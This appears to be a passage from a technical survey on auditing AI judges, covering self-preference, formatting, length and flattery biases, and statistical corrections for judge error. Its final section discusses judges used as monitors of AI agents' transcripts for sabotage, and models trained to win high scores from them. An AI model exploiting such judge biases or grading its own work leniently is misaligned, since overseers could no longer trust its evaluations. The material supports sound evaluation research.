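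The conflict is smaller than it looks. A shift of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as small because the conversation format had a much larger effect. Anthropic's largest figure, 0.4 points out of 10, is also below 0.5.

Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks. Whether a story idea is original is largely a matter of opinion, so a label can influence its score more than the score of a patch with an obvious security hole. Other results fit this explanation. In the story task, the label affected originality much more than coherence, which depends on whether the constraints contradict each other. The overall shift for research proposals was only about 2% of the scale. Saraf and colleagues found that labels changed ratings of informativeness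 the most and conciseness the least.

Wording could also matter. The self-label in the story task added that the judge had chosen the constraints as the most useful ones, which may have encouraged it to stand by the choice. But Khullar and colleagues tried several phrasings in their baseline, including requests to judge fairly or objectively, and found little difference. The two studies also used different models. Testing both sets of labels on both tasks with the same judges could separate these explanations.

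### Auditing a judge that grades its own work

Most audits use fixed examples because researchers can label them once and reuse them for every judge. If a coding agent will review its own patches in the same conversation where it wrote them, such an audit can seriously overestimate its reliability as a judge. Removing names from the examples doesn't help, because the deployed judge can still infer from its earlier turns that it wrote the patch.

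The audit should therefore use the format that the judge will use in practice. The auditor has the judge do the work and grade it in the same conversation, then shows the same work to a fresh copy of the judge as a user's submission. Measuring the difference between the two scores requires no gold labels, because the work is identical. Labels are still needed to measure how many bad outputs the judge accepts in each format, and human experts can only provide them after the judge has produced the work.

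It may be easier to avoid the problem by always grading in a new conversation. This takes more compute because the judge has to process the material again, whereas a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse earlier computation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends using a separate conversation and cites Tsui, who found that models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors when a user presented them. The paper predicts that a fresh session would remove this blind spot but doesn't measure this directly.

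A new conversation removes only the bias that comes from the format. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, for example, GPT-5's leniency towards its own code lay in which failures it missed, and it may miss the same ones in a new conversation.

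## Changing one surface feature at a time to expose proxy preferences

To find proxy preferences, researchers keep an answer's content the same and change one feature of its presentation, such as its length, formatting or tone, or add a citation to an authority. If the verdict changes but the quality of the content doesn't, the judge was responding to that feature. This can be hard to establish because a change in presentation can also make an answer better or worse.

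*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, an early systematic version of this method that covers 12 biases. In most of its tests, a judge compares two answers, a model alters one of them or the instructions, and the judge compares the answers again. To test for deference to authority, for example, GPT-4 added an invented book reference to the weaker answer. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

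Verdicts can also change on a rerun, so CALM repeats the original comparison and reports the share of matching verdicts as the consistency rate. Fake citations left 78.7% of GPT-4o's verdicts unchanged, compared with 92.5% on a rerun, so the citations probably changed about 14% of the verdicts. For GPT-4-Turbo, 84.6% of verdicts stayed the same with fake citations and 85.6% on a rerun, so nearly all of the changes were ordinary inconsistency.

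CALM uses no human ratings of the altered answers, because Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid their cost and subjectivity. This makes some results hard to interpret. When a model rewrote answers to factual questions in an emotional tone, the six judges kept only 65% to 80% of their verdicts, and they tended to choose against the emotional version. Many people would also think less of a maths solution written in an emotional tone, so without human ratings it is hard to tell whether the judges were biased or shared a common human preference.

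### Pairs that should tie

Another option is to have the judge compare two versions of the same answer, so that the right verdict is a tie by construction. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with 50 questions on maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced each answer once in plain prose and once in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. Five judges saw each pair in both orders. The bias score is

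bias = share of verdicts for the version with the feature − share for the version without it

A judge that picks markdown in 80% of cases, prose in 12% and a tie in 8% scores 0.80 − 0.12 = +0.68. A score of 0 means the judge has no overall preference, and a negative score means it prefers the version without the feature.

Soumik used the same formula for length, with pairs of a short answer and an expanded version that was meant to add no new facts. These are the results, with two further checks:

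| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards the longer version | Prefers a complete answer to a truncated one | Picks markdown in 30 pairs that people also judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% | 53% |
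| People | – | – | – | 57% |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. Their preference was strongest on technical and factual questions and weakest on creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4's preference score, for example, was +1.00 for maths and 0 for creative writing. Soumik notes that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, so a tie may not always be the right verdict.

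The last column tests this possibility. Two people, one of them Soumik, chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed on only 53% of the pairs. So the readers had no clear preference, while four judges exceeded the human rate by 17 to 40 points and GPT-4o was close to it. With two raters and 30 pairs, the human rate could easily be 13 points higher or lower, but the gap for the Gemini judges would still be large. The sample is too small to show whether people also prefer markdown for maths.

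### Length or completeness?

The truncated answers help separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version of each really was better. A judge that rewards length should prefer both the padded answers and the complete ones. A judge that rewards completeness should prefer the complete answers but not the padded ones. A judge that responds to neither should show no preference in either test.

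Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o fit the second description. The two Gemini judges and Llama preferred the longer version in both tests, so they give at least some credit for length itself. The truncation test alone could not have shown this, because nearly every judge passed it. It was also easy, since the complete answer always came first and the other one stopped partway through.

The length scores are less certain than they appear in the table. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so the scores for Claude and GPT-4o are consistent with no bias in either direction. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the rewrite meant to be longer was actually shorter than the original. Soumik's score correctly counts the original as the longer version in those pairs, but the original may also have contained more information than the rewrite.

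The direction of the length bias also depended on the prompt. When the judges had to reason step by step before giving a verdict, Claude's preference for markdown fell from +0.68 to +0.49, but GPT-4o's preference for the longer version rose from −0.04 to +0.26. An auditor who changes a judge's prompt to reduce one bias should therefore test the others again.

### Giving the worse answer the appealing feature

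A preference that decides a tie may be too weak to make a judge choose a worse answer. JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduced, tests for this. It covers 12 biases and works as follows for features such as length, formatting and confident tone:

1. Take pairs of answers in which human raters preferred one answer to the other.
2. Have Gemini 2.0 Flash remove the feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one, changing as little else as possible.
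3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten answers, and keep only the pairs in which it still prefers the answer that people preferred.
4. Ask each judge to compare the original answers and then the rewritten ones.

The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

bias sensitivity rate = correct verdicts that become wrong after the change / all verdicts that were correct before it

If a judge gets 80 of 100 original pairs right and then gets 12 of those 80 wrong after the rewrite, its rate is 15%. The rate excludes pairs the judge originally got wrong, so a judge that lacks knowledge does not automatically look biased.

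Across 18 judges, the rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically to grade. Four of the judges were almost equally accurate on the original pairs:

| Judge | Correct on original pairs | Sensitivity, all tests | Sensitivity to length | Sensitivity to formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
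| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 38.2% | 35.2% |

The last two are reward models, which output a score instead of a written verdict. They were run on only nine of the 12 tests. They were equally accurate, but one was twice as sensitive as the other.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, because better answers often have appealing features too in ordinary data. Suppose the better answer is also the longer one in 80 of 100 pairs. A judge that always picks the longer answer gets 80% right, and so does a judge that reads carefully but makes 20 mistakes. An audit that only measures agreement with gold labels on these pairs can't distinguish the two. If someone rewrites the pairs so that the worse answer is always longer, the judge that picks by length gets every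 pair wrong, while the careful judge may do as well as before.

JudgeBiasBench has no equivalent of CALM's rerun, so random changes count as bias in its sensitivity rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 of 4,504 items but from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 1,087 new mistakes and 118 corrections, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

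The filter in step 3 can also hide bias. It removed any pair that Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged because of formatting, and only 304 of the 500 formatting pairs remained. JudgeBiasBench may therefore understate any preference that a judge shares with Gemini, which had the strongest preference for markdown of Soumik's five judges. Two PhD students checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97% of them, but this check can't detect pairs that the filter wrongly removed.

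In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues tested newer judges on questions with known answers. They had Llama 3.3 70B add invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 78.8% of 500 pairs, and the much smaller Gemma 4 26B did so in 51.0%. Other features had less effect on Opus. It was right 99.0% of the time when the wrong answer sounded confident and the right one hesitant, and 97.6% of the time when the wrong answer to a maths problem had professional formatting.

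These figures don't show how many of the mistakes Opus would have made without the citations. But when Yin and colleagues warned it about fake authority in the prompt, it corrected 62 of its 106 mistakes and made about three new ones. The citations therefore seem to explain more than half of its mistakes.

The formatting results are compatible with Soumik's, although the models and tasks differ. A judge may prefer the formatted answer when two answers are equally good, but still reject it when it contains a clear mistake. Tests with equally good answers matter most when a judge ranks models of similar quality, while tests with clear mistakes matter most when it has to catch errors.

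### Locating the preference inside the judge

Researchers can also look for these preferences in a judge's internal activations. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) compares the activations of three open models on the same answers with and without cues, such as a note that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful. Each type of cue shifted the activations in a characteristic direction. Adding that shift to the activations for an unaltered answer lowered its score, and subtracting it from those for an altered answer largely restored the score. Random shifts of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. On three benchmarks not used to find these directions, a simple predictor based on them predicted which cues would lower a score with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a model that used only the text. An auditor can use this method to detect that a judge is responding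 to a cue, but someone still has to decide whether the cue should matter.

### Why verdicts alone can't separate bias from quality

Many audits have only ordinary outputs, with no altered versions. It seems natural to estimate how much a judge rewards length in these outputs and subtract that amount. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, a different team, show why this can't work from the judge's pairwise verdicts alone. They start from a standard model of comparisons:

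P(judge picks answer 1 over answer 2) = σ(θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's true quality, x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, c is the judge's bonus for length, and κ is the advantage of coming first. Now add any amount δ to the quality of every long answer and take δ off the bonus:

(θ₁ + δx₁) − (θ₂ + δx₂) + (c − δ)(x₁ − x₂) = θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)

The two changes cancel, so every probability stays the same. For example, these two judges behave identically, leaving out the effect of order:

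| | Quality of long answer | Quality of short answer | Bonus for length | Judge picks long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased judge | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 62% |
| Fair judge | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 62% |

The first judge usually picks the worse answer and the second usually picks the better one. More comparisons would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which row is correct. Testing for position bias avoids this problem because the same two answers can be shown in both orders.

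Xu and colleagues tested whether real verdicts contain any information about the length bonus. They fixed the bonus at a series of values, re-estimated the answers' quality for each one, and checked how well the model fitted the verdicts. If the verdicts contained information about the bonus, some values would fit better than others. Every value fitted equally well in all 48 sets of comparisons, including the largest sets, which had about 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

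A statistical program can still produce an estimate, but only with an extra assumption. The usual one is that true quality has no connection with length. With only weak limits on the size of the bonus, the estimate is then approximately

estimated bonus ≈ covariance of apparent quality and length / variance of length

Apparent quality, θ + cx, is the quality that the verdicts imply before any correction for length. The formula therefore counts the whole association between length and winning as bias. In simulations, this correction helped when length was only weakly correlated with quality, but did harm once the correlation passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

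Correcting for length can remove some real quality, as it did with SummEval, a set of rated news summaries. People tended to score longer summaries higher (length coefficient +0.79), perhaps because they covered more of the article. After the correction, the share of the best summaries that the ranking identified fell from 52% to 43% over 20 articles.

On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs with human labels, whether a judge needs correcting for length depends on the part of the data it is grading. In one part, where the worse answer is deliberately attractive, GPT-4o-mini picked the longer answer 40% of the time, but the longer answer was better only 13% of the time according to the human labels. A correction for length and formatting raised the judge's agreement with the labels from 58% to 86%. In another part, made up of ordinary pairs, the judge picked the longer answer 55% of the time and it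 was better 56% of the time, so there was nothing to correct. Xu and colleagues needed the human labels both to tell the two cases apart and to fit a correction that worked.

### What altered answers add

Comparing altered versions of the same answer avoids the mathematical problem. If a judge compares a long and a short version of the same content, θ is the same for both and cancels out, leaving only the length bonus and the effect of order. When Xu and colleagues wrote each answer in both versions and set their quality as equal in the model, the verdicts contained information about the bonus, and larger samples contained more.

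However, the test still relies on an assumption that the judge's verdicts can't confirm, which is that the two versions are equally good. An extra clause that a researcher considers empty may help a patient understand a diagnosis. The result also depends on how an answer is lengthened. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every one of Xu and colleagues' pairs with equal content, but it penalised obvious filler. An audit that used only filler would have missed the preference for elaboration.

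A small number of trusted labels can also show whether a correction is safe to use. Xu and colleagues propose applying a correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more labelled pairs, no harmful correction passed this check in their experiments on 60 sets of answers. But even with 40 labelled pairs, helpful corrections passed only 59% of the time.

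### Do people prefer the same features?

The most direct check is to show people the same altered pairs that the judges see. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a model rewrote 100 answers to add the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it. The judges compared these two rewrites. Because a model had rewritten both, rewriting alone could not explain a preference. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the gold label.

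The study measured skew, which is how often a judge or the human majority picks the version with the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often the two disagree on individual pairs. Both are necessary because disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out in the gap between the judge's skew and the humans', as they can in the excess.

The largest gap in skew that Bharadwaj and colleagues highlight was for flattery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. Subtracting the human rate, as in the first section, gives a proxy preference of about 25 to 35 percentage points. Across all five features, models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that disagreement is noise, because a second group of people would also disagree with the first on close pairs.

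Lists gave a different result. Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and four reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, so people must usually have preferred the lists too. In a test where every pair should tie, this shared preference would look like a severe bias. Soumik's two raters had no such clear preference for markdown, which suggests that whether people prefer such formatting depends on the readers and the questions. An auditor therefore needs labels from the kinds of people and tasks that the judge will serve.

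### Proxy preferences in the gold labels

Human raters may have proxy preferences too. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 human comparisons from the data used to train the four reward models. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Structured answers may often be better, so this doesn't prove that the raters were biased, but a model trained on their choices could still learn to treat structure as a sign of quality.

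Training seems to exaggerate such patterns. In the altered pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, so people slightly disliked them overall, but +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

As with replacement tests, an audit can't detect a preference that the judge shares with the human raters. If only the humans overrate a feature, a fair judge looks biased against it. This could easily happen with length, which people rewarded more than AI judges did in the study by Maia Polo and colleagues.

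Auditors can test their raters the same way they test the judge, by including some altered pairs after experts have checked their content line by line. If the raters also favour the version with the citation or the longer explanation, their labels are a poor standard for that feature. This matters less when the judge's task is to predict which answer users will like, because a preference that users share is part of what it should predict. But if the judge checks whether a medical answer is correct, formatting should make no difference even if every reader likes it, and the gold label should come from an expert who has verified the facts.

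## How many gold labels an audit needs and how to correct a judge's scores

A replacement test can work with 100 or so labelled items, but an audit that looks for a bias of a few percentage points needs many more. A common rule of thumb for comparing two rates is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of items in each group, p is the average of the two rates, and d is the smallest difference the audit should detect. For example, the two rates could be how often a judge picks its own answers and how often experts pick them, which makes d the excess from the first section. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both rates. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does the same kind of calculation.

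When rates are near 50%, detecting a 7-point bias takes about 820 labelled items per group, and detecting a 2-point bias takes 10,000. An audit with 100 items per group can reliably detect only a bias of about 20 points or more.

### Pairing and repeated prompts

The rule of thumb assumes that the judge and the experts grade different pairs of answers. If they grade the same pairs, only their disagreements add noise, so the audit needs fewer labels. With q as the share of pairs on which they disagree,

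n ≈ 8 × (q − d²) / d²

| Bias to detect | Separate items, per group | Same items for both, with 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 | 150 |
| 7 points | 820 | 320 |
| 2 points | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Pairing also helps when an audit compares answers from two models, because a prompt that is hard for one is often hard for the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference between the two models' scores on each question. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference, so half as many prompts give the same precision.

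Several outputs for the same prompt don't count as independent items, but the formula Kohli used for panels of judges can estimate how many independent outputs they are equivalent to. With 200 prompts, five outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between errors on the same prompt, 1,000 labelled outputs are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 333 independent ones.

The effect can be large. Miller calculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. An auditor can use standard errors that allow for such clusters, or estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the second method for paraphrased questions, and cites a finding by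 Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Adding more AI judges doesn't replace human labels. Hossain and colleagues found that treating ten judges as independent changed the result of a significance test in up to 28% of their comparisons.

### Why the two error rates belong apart

As the example with Cohen's kappa showed, a judge can be accurate overall and still miss most bad outputs. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore studied this problem in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether the comments from all 14 were valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, and labelling five of those took about 200 hours.

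Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Because only about 7.5% of comments were invalid, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would label 907 of 1,000 comments correctly while passing 56 of the 75 invalid ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but passed the fewest valid ones (83.8%). On the same 1,000 comments, it would get only about 815 right. Choosing a judge by accuracy would therefore rule out the one that catches the most invalid comments. Which judge is better depends on whether passing an invalid comment does more harm than rejecting a valid one, so an audit should report sensitivity and specificity separately.

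Combining the judges helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, and failing a comment whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9%. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges.

### Correcting a pass rate

Once an auditor knows both rates, it is possible to correct a judge's average score. Let θ be the true share of good outputs. The judge passes some of the good outputs and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

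observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

observed pass rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 and passes 66% of outputs, the corrected pass rate is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 60%.

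This judge's raw scores are too high for models that truly pass less than 75% of the time and too low for models that pass more often. A model with a true pass rate of 90% gets a raw score of 84%, and the true 30-point gap between the two models shrinks to 18 points in the raw scores.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The interval around the corrected rate must account for three sources of error. Suppose the judge in the example grades 10,000 outputs, and experts label a separate random sample of 200 and find 120 good and 80 bad.

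| Source of uncertainty | Contribution to the variance | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs that the judge graded | observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / outputs graded | 0.00002 |
| Specificity | (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / labelled bad outputs | 0.00042 |
| Sensitivity | θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / labelled good outputs | 0.00027 |

The auditor adds these up and divides by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², which is 0.36 here. The square root of the result is the standard error, 4.4 points, so the 95% interval is 60% plus or minus 8.7 points. Lee and colleagues also make a small adjustment for samples with few labels.

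Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so having the judge grade another 10,000 outputs would barely reduce it. An interval calculated without accounting for the judge's errors would be 66% plus or minus 0.9 points, which is narrow but excludes the true value.

Dividing by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Youden's J) also makes a weak judge's scores hard to correct accurately. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It is about 0.21 for the typical Singapore judge, so the correction multiplies any error in the numerator by almost five.

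Bad outputs can also be scarce. If 7.5% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 200 contains only about 15 of them, too few for a good estimate of specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels between good and bad outputs to make the interval as short as possible. Labelling more of the outputs that the judge failed would make the judge's specificity look too high, unless the analysis gives those outputs less weight.

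In the example, the auditor would do better to ignore the judge and use only the 200 expert labels, which give an estimate of 60% plus or minus 6.8 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is better than human labels alone, assuming the judge can grade unlimited outputs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the outputs are good. With both at 90%, the correction is better for true pass rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval.

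### When error rates depend on the author

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate whoever wrote the output. A judge with self-preference breaks this assumption. Suppose two models both truly pass 70% of the time, and the judge is one of them. It catches 90% of the other model's bad outputs but only 80% of its own:

| | Other model's outputs | Judge's own outputs |
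|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Observed pass rate | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| Corrected with a specificity of 0.90 | 70% | 73.5% |
| Corrected with the author's own specificity | 70% | 70% |

Using 0.90 for both models increases the unfair advantage the judge gives one of them from 3 points to 3.5, because the formula divides the observed gap by 0.85. More labels from the other model would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate. The auditor has to estimate the error rates separately for each model.

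Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this mistake. If the auditor corrects one author's score with rates from another, then

bias = [θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Each difference is the author's own rate minus the borrowed rate, and the denominator uses the borrowed rates. In the example, the bias is (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10) / 0.85, or about 3.5 percentage points.

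The mistake can be much larger with real judges. Fiedler had Mistral Large read the reasoning that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote for multiple-choice questions, with the final answer removed, and decide whether it led to the correct answer. The table shows how far Gemma was ahead of Qwen, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 points | +0.3 points |
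| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, the judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct work but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma was actually ahead, but correcting both models' scores with Qwen's rates made it appear far behind, with apparent certainty. Using each model's own rates removed the false certainty, but the judge graded Gemma's biology answers so poorly (a Youden's J of 0.09) that the interval became useless.

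Mistral made neither of the two models, so error rates can differ between authors without any self-preference or family bias. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, is from the same family as Gemma 3 but was also harsher on Gemma 3's correct biology answers than on Qwen's.

The maths results show why an audit shouldn't rely on a significance test to decide whether to share error rates between models. The difference in Youden's J between the two models was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction gave a wrong answer that looked certain. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates for each model, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion when the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models.

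Detecting such differences takes many labels because specificity is measured only on bad outputs. By the rule of thumb, telling a specificity of 0.80 from one of 0.90 takes about 200 bad outputs per author. If 30% of outputs are bad, experts must label about 680 outputs per author to find that many.

Jain and colleagues tried to save labels by assuming that each judge's error rates are the same for every author model. They fitted the error rates of all 14 judges and the quality of all 14 authors together, using expert labels for up to five authors. With labels for five, their estimate for the sixth labelled author was off by 1.2 points on average. This provides little evidence that assuming shared error rates is safe, because four of the six labelled authors had almost the same share of valid comments, between 92.8% and 93.5%. Guessing that each author matches the average of the other five,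 without using a judge, would be off by only 2.3 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels more efficiently. It measures the judge's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity:

1. Have the judge grade a large number of outputs from one author, and take the average.
2. Have experts label a small random sample of that author's outputs, which the judge grades too.
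3. On this sample, subtract the judge's average from the experts' average.
4. Add the difference to the average from step 1.

In the earlier example, the judge passes 66% of the 10,000 outputs. On the 200 labelled outputs, it passes 132 (66%) and the experts pass 120 (60%). The judge's pass rate is 6 points higher than the experts', so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 66% − 6 points = 60%. When the score is a win rate, the amount subtracted is the excess from the first section, so an audit that measures the excess for each author already provides the correction.

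A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. If they are worthless, it falls back on the expert labels alone. For the same 200 labels, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 60% | 8.7 points |
| Expert labels alone | 60% | 6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 5.9 points |
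| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 60% | 5.4 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction formula in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes as labels, about 40 to 50 per pair of models. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the correction formula and 27 to 30 with the weighted method. But the same number of human votes alone would give an interval of about 25 points, so these judges added no precision. Both judges were little better than chance on some pairs, and their estimated error rates varied from pair to pair.

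Unlike prediction-powered inference, the correction formula still works if the labelled sample has a different share of good outputs from the full set, as long as the error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that represents the outputs under evaluation, so every new author requires new labels. Fiedler shows that adapting it to use another author's labels turns it into the correction formula, with the same risk of bias.

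Prediction-powered inference also did better on the multiple-choice questions. With the same total number of labels as the shared correction, split between the two models, the weighted version estimated the gap in maths at −0.9 points (−8.4 to +5.9), close to the true value. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) narrowly excluded the true value.

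### When the judge is weaker than the model it grades

A weak judge can save only a limited number of labels, however many outputs it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that the best possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels:

largest possible saving factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

A factor of 2 means that 500 labels with the judge's help are as good as 1,000 without it. Their main theorem says that ρ² is at most 0.5, and the factor therefore at most 2, if

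0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the gold labels ≤ model's true pass rate

The result applies to pass/fail scores, with a random sample of gold labels and any unbiased estimator. It also assumes the auditor doesn't know the judge's error rates for this model in advance.

A judge that passes everything agrees with the gold labels at a rate equal to the model's true pass rate, so the condition covers any judge whose agreement rate is no higher than that. The typical Singapore judge meets the condition, since it was right about 91% of the time and 92.5% of the comments were valid. Its ρ² is about 0.06, so it would save about 6% of the labels, far less than the theorem allows.

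On questions with two options, a judge that works out its own answers agrees with the gold labels exactly as often as it answers correctly. The condition then means that the judge is no better at the task than the model. Such a judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 15 more. The judge marks each extra correct answer wrong because it differs from the judge's answer, and marks the models' remaining wrong answers correct because they match. So it gives A 95% and B 85%, when their true scores are 85% and 95%.

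Dorner and colleagues tested the limit with models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU and MT-Bench. With pass/fail verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when the best models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, it was often much lower. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor, but it stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

A better judge can save more gold labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. Even a generally weaker judge could be this accurate on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

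Another option, which the theorem doesn't cover, is to accept a little bias in exchange for less noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a range that the labels make plausible, then estimates them together with the pass rate. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% with separate error rates for outputs on which the judge was more or less confident. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

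## What a passed audit leaves uncertain in high-stakes oversight

Suppose an AI judge has passed its tests for self-preference, family bias and proxy preferences, and agrees with experts about as often as they agree with each other. A developer now wants to use it to check AI agents' transcripts for sabotage, where missing a single case could lead to serious harm. The audit covered a few hundred existing outputs that experts could grade. The judge will assess millions of others, some from models trained to get high scores from it.

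### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

If a judge misgrades a share p of outputs, the chance that it grades n independent outputs without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who sees no mistakes can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting the chance to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

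upper limit on p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below assumes that one expert spends five minutes on each item:

| Items graded without a mistake | Upper limit on the error rate | Mistakes this allows per million outputs | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 250 hours |
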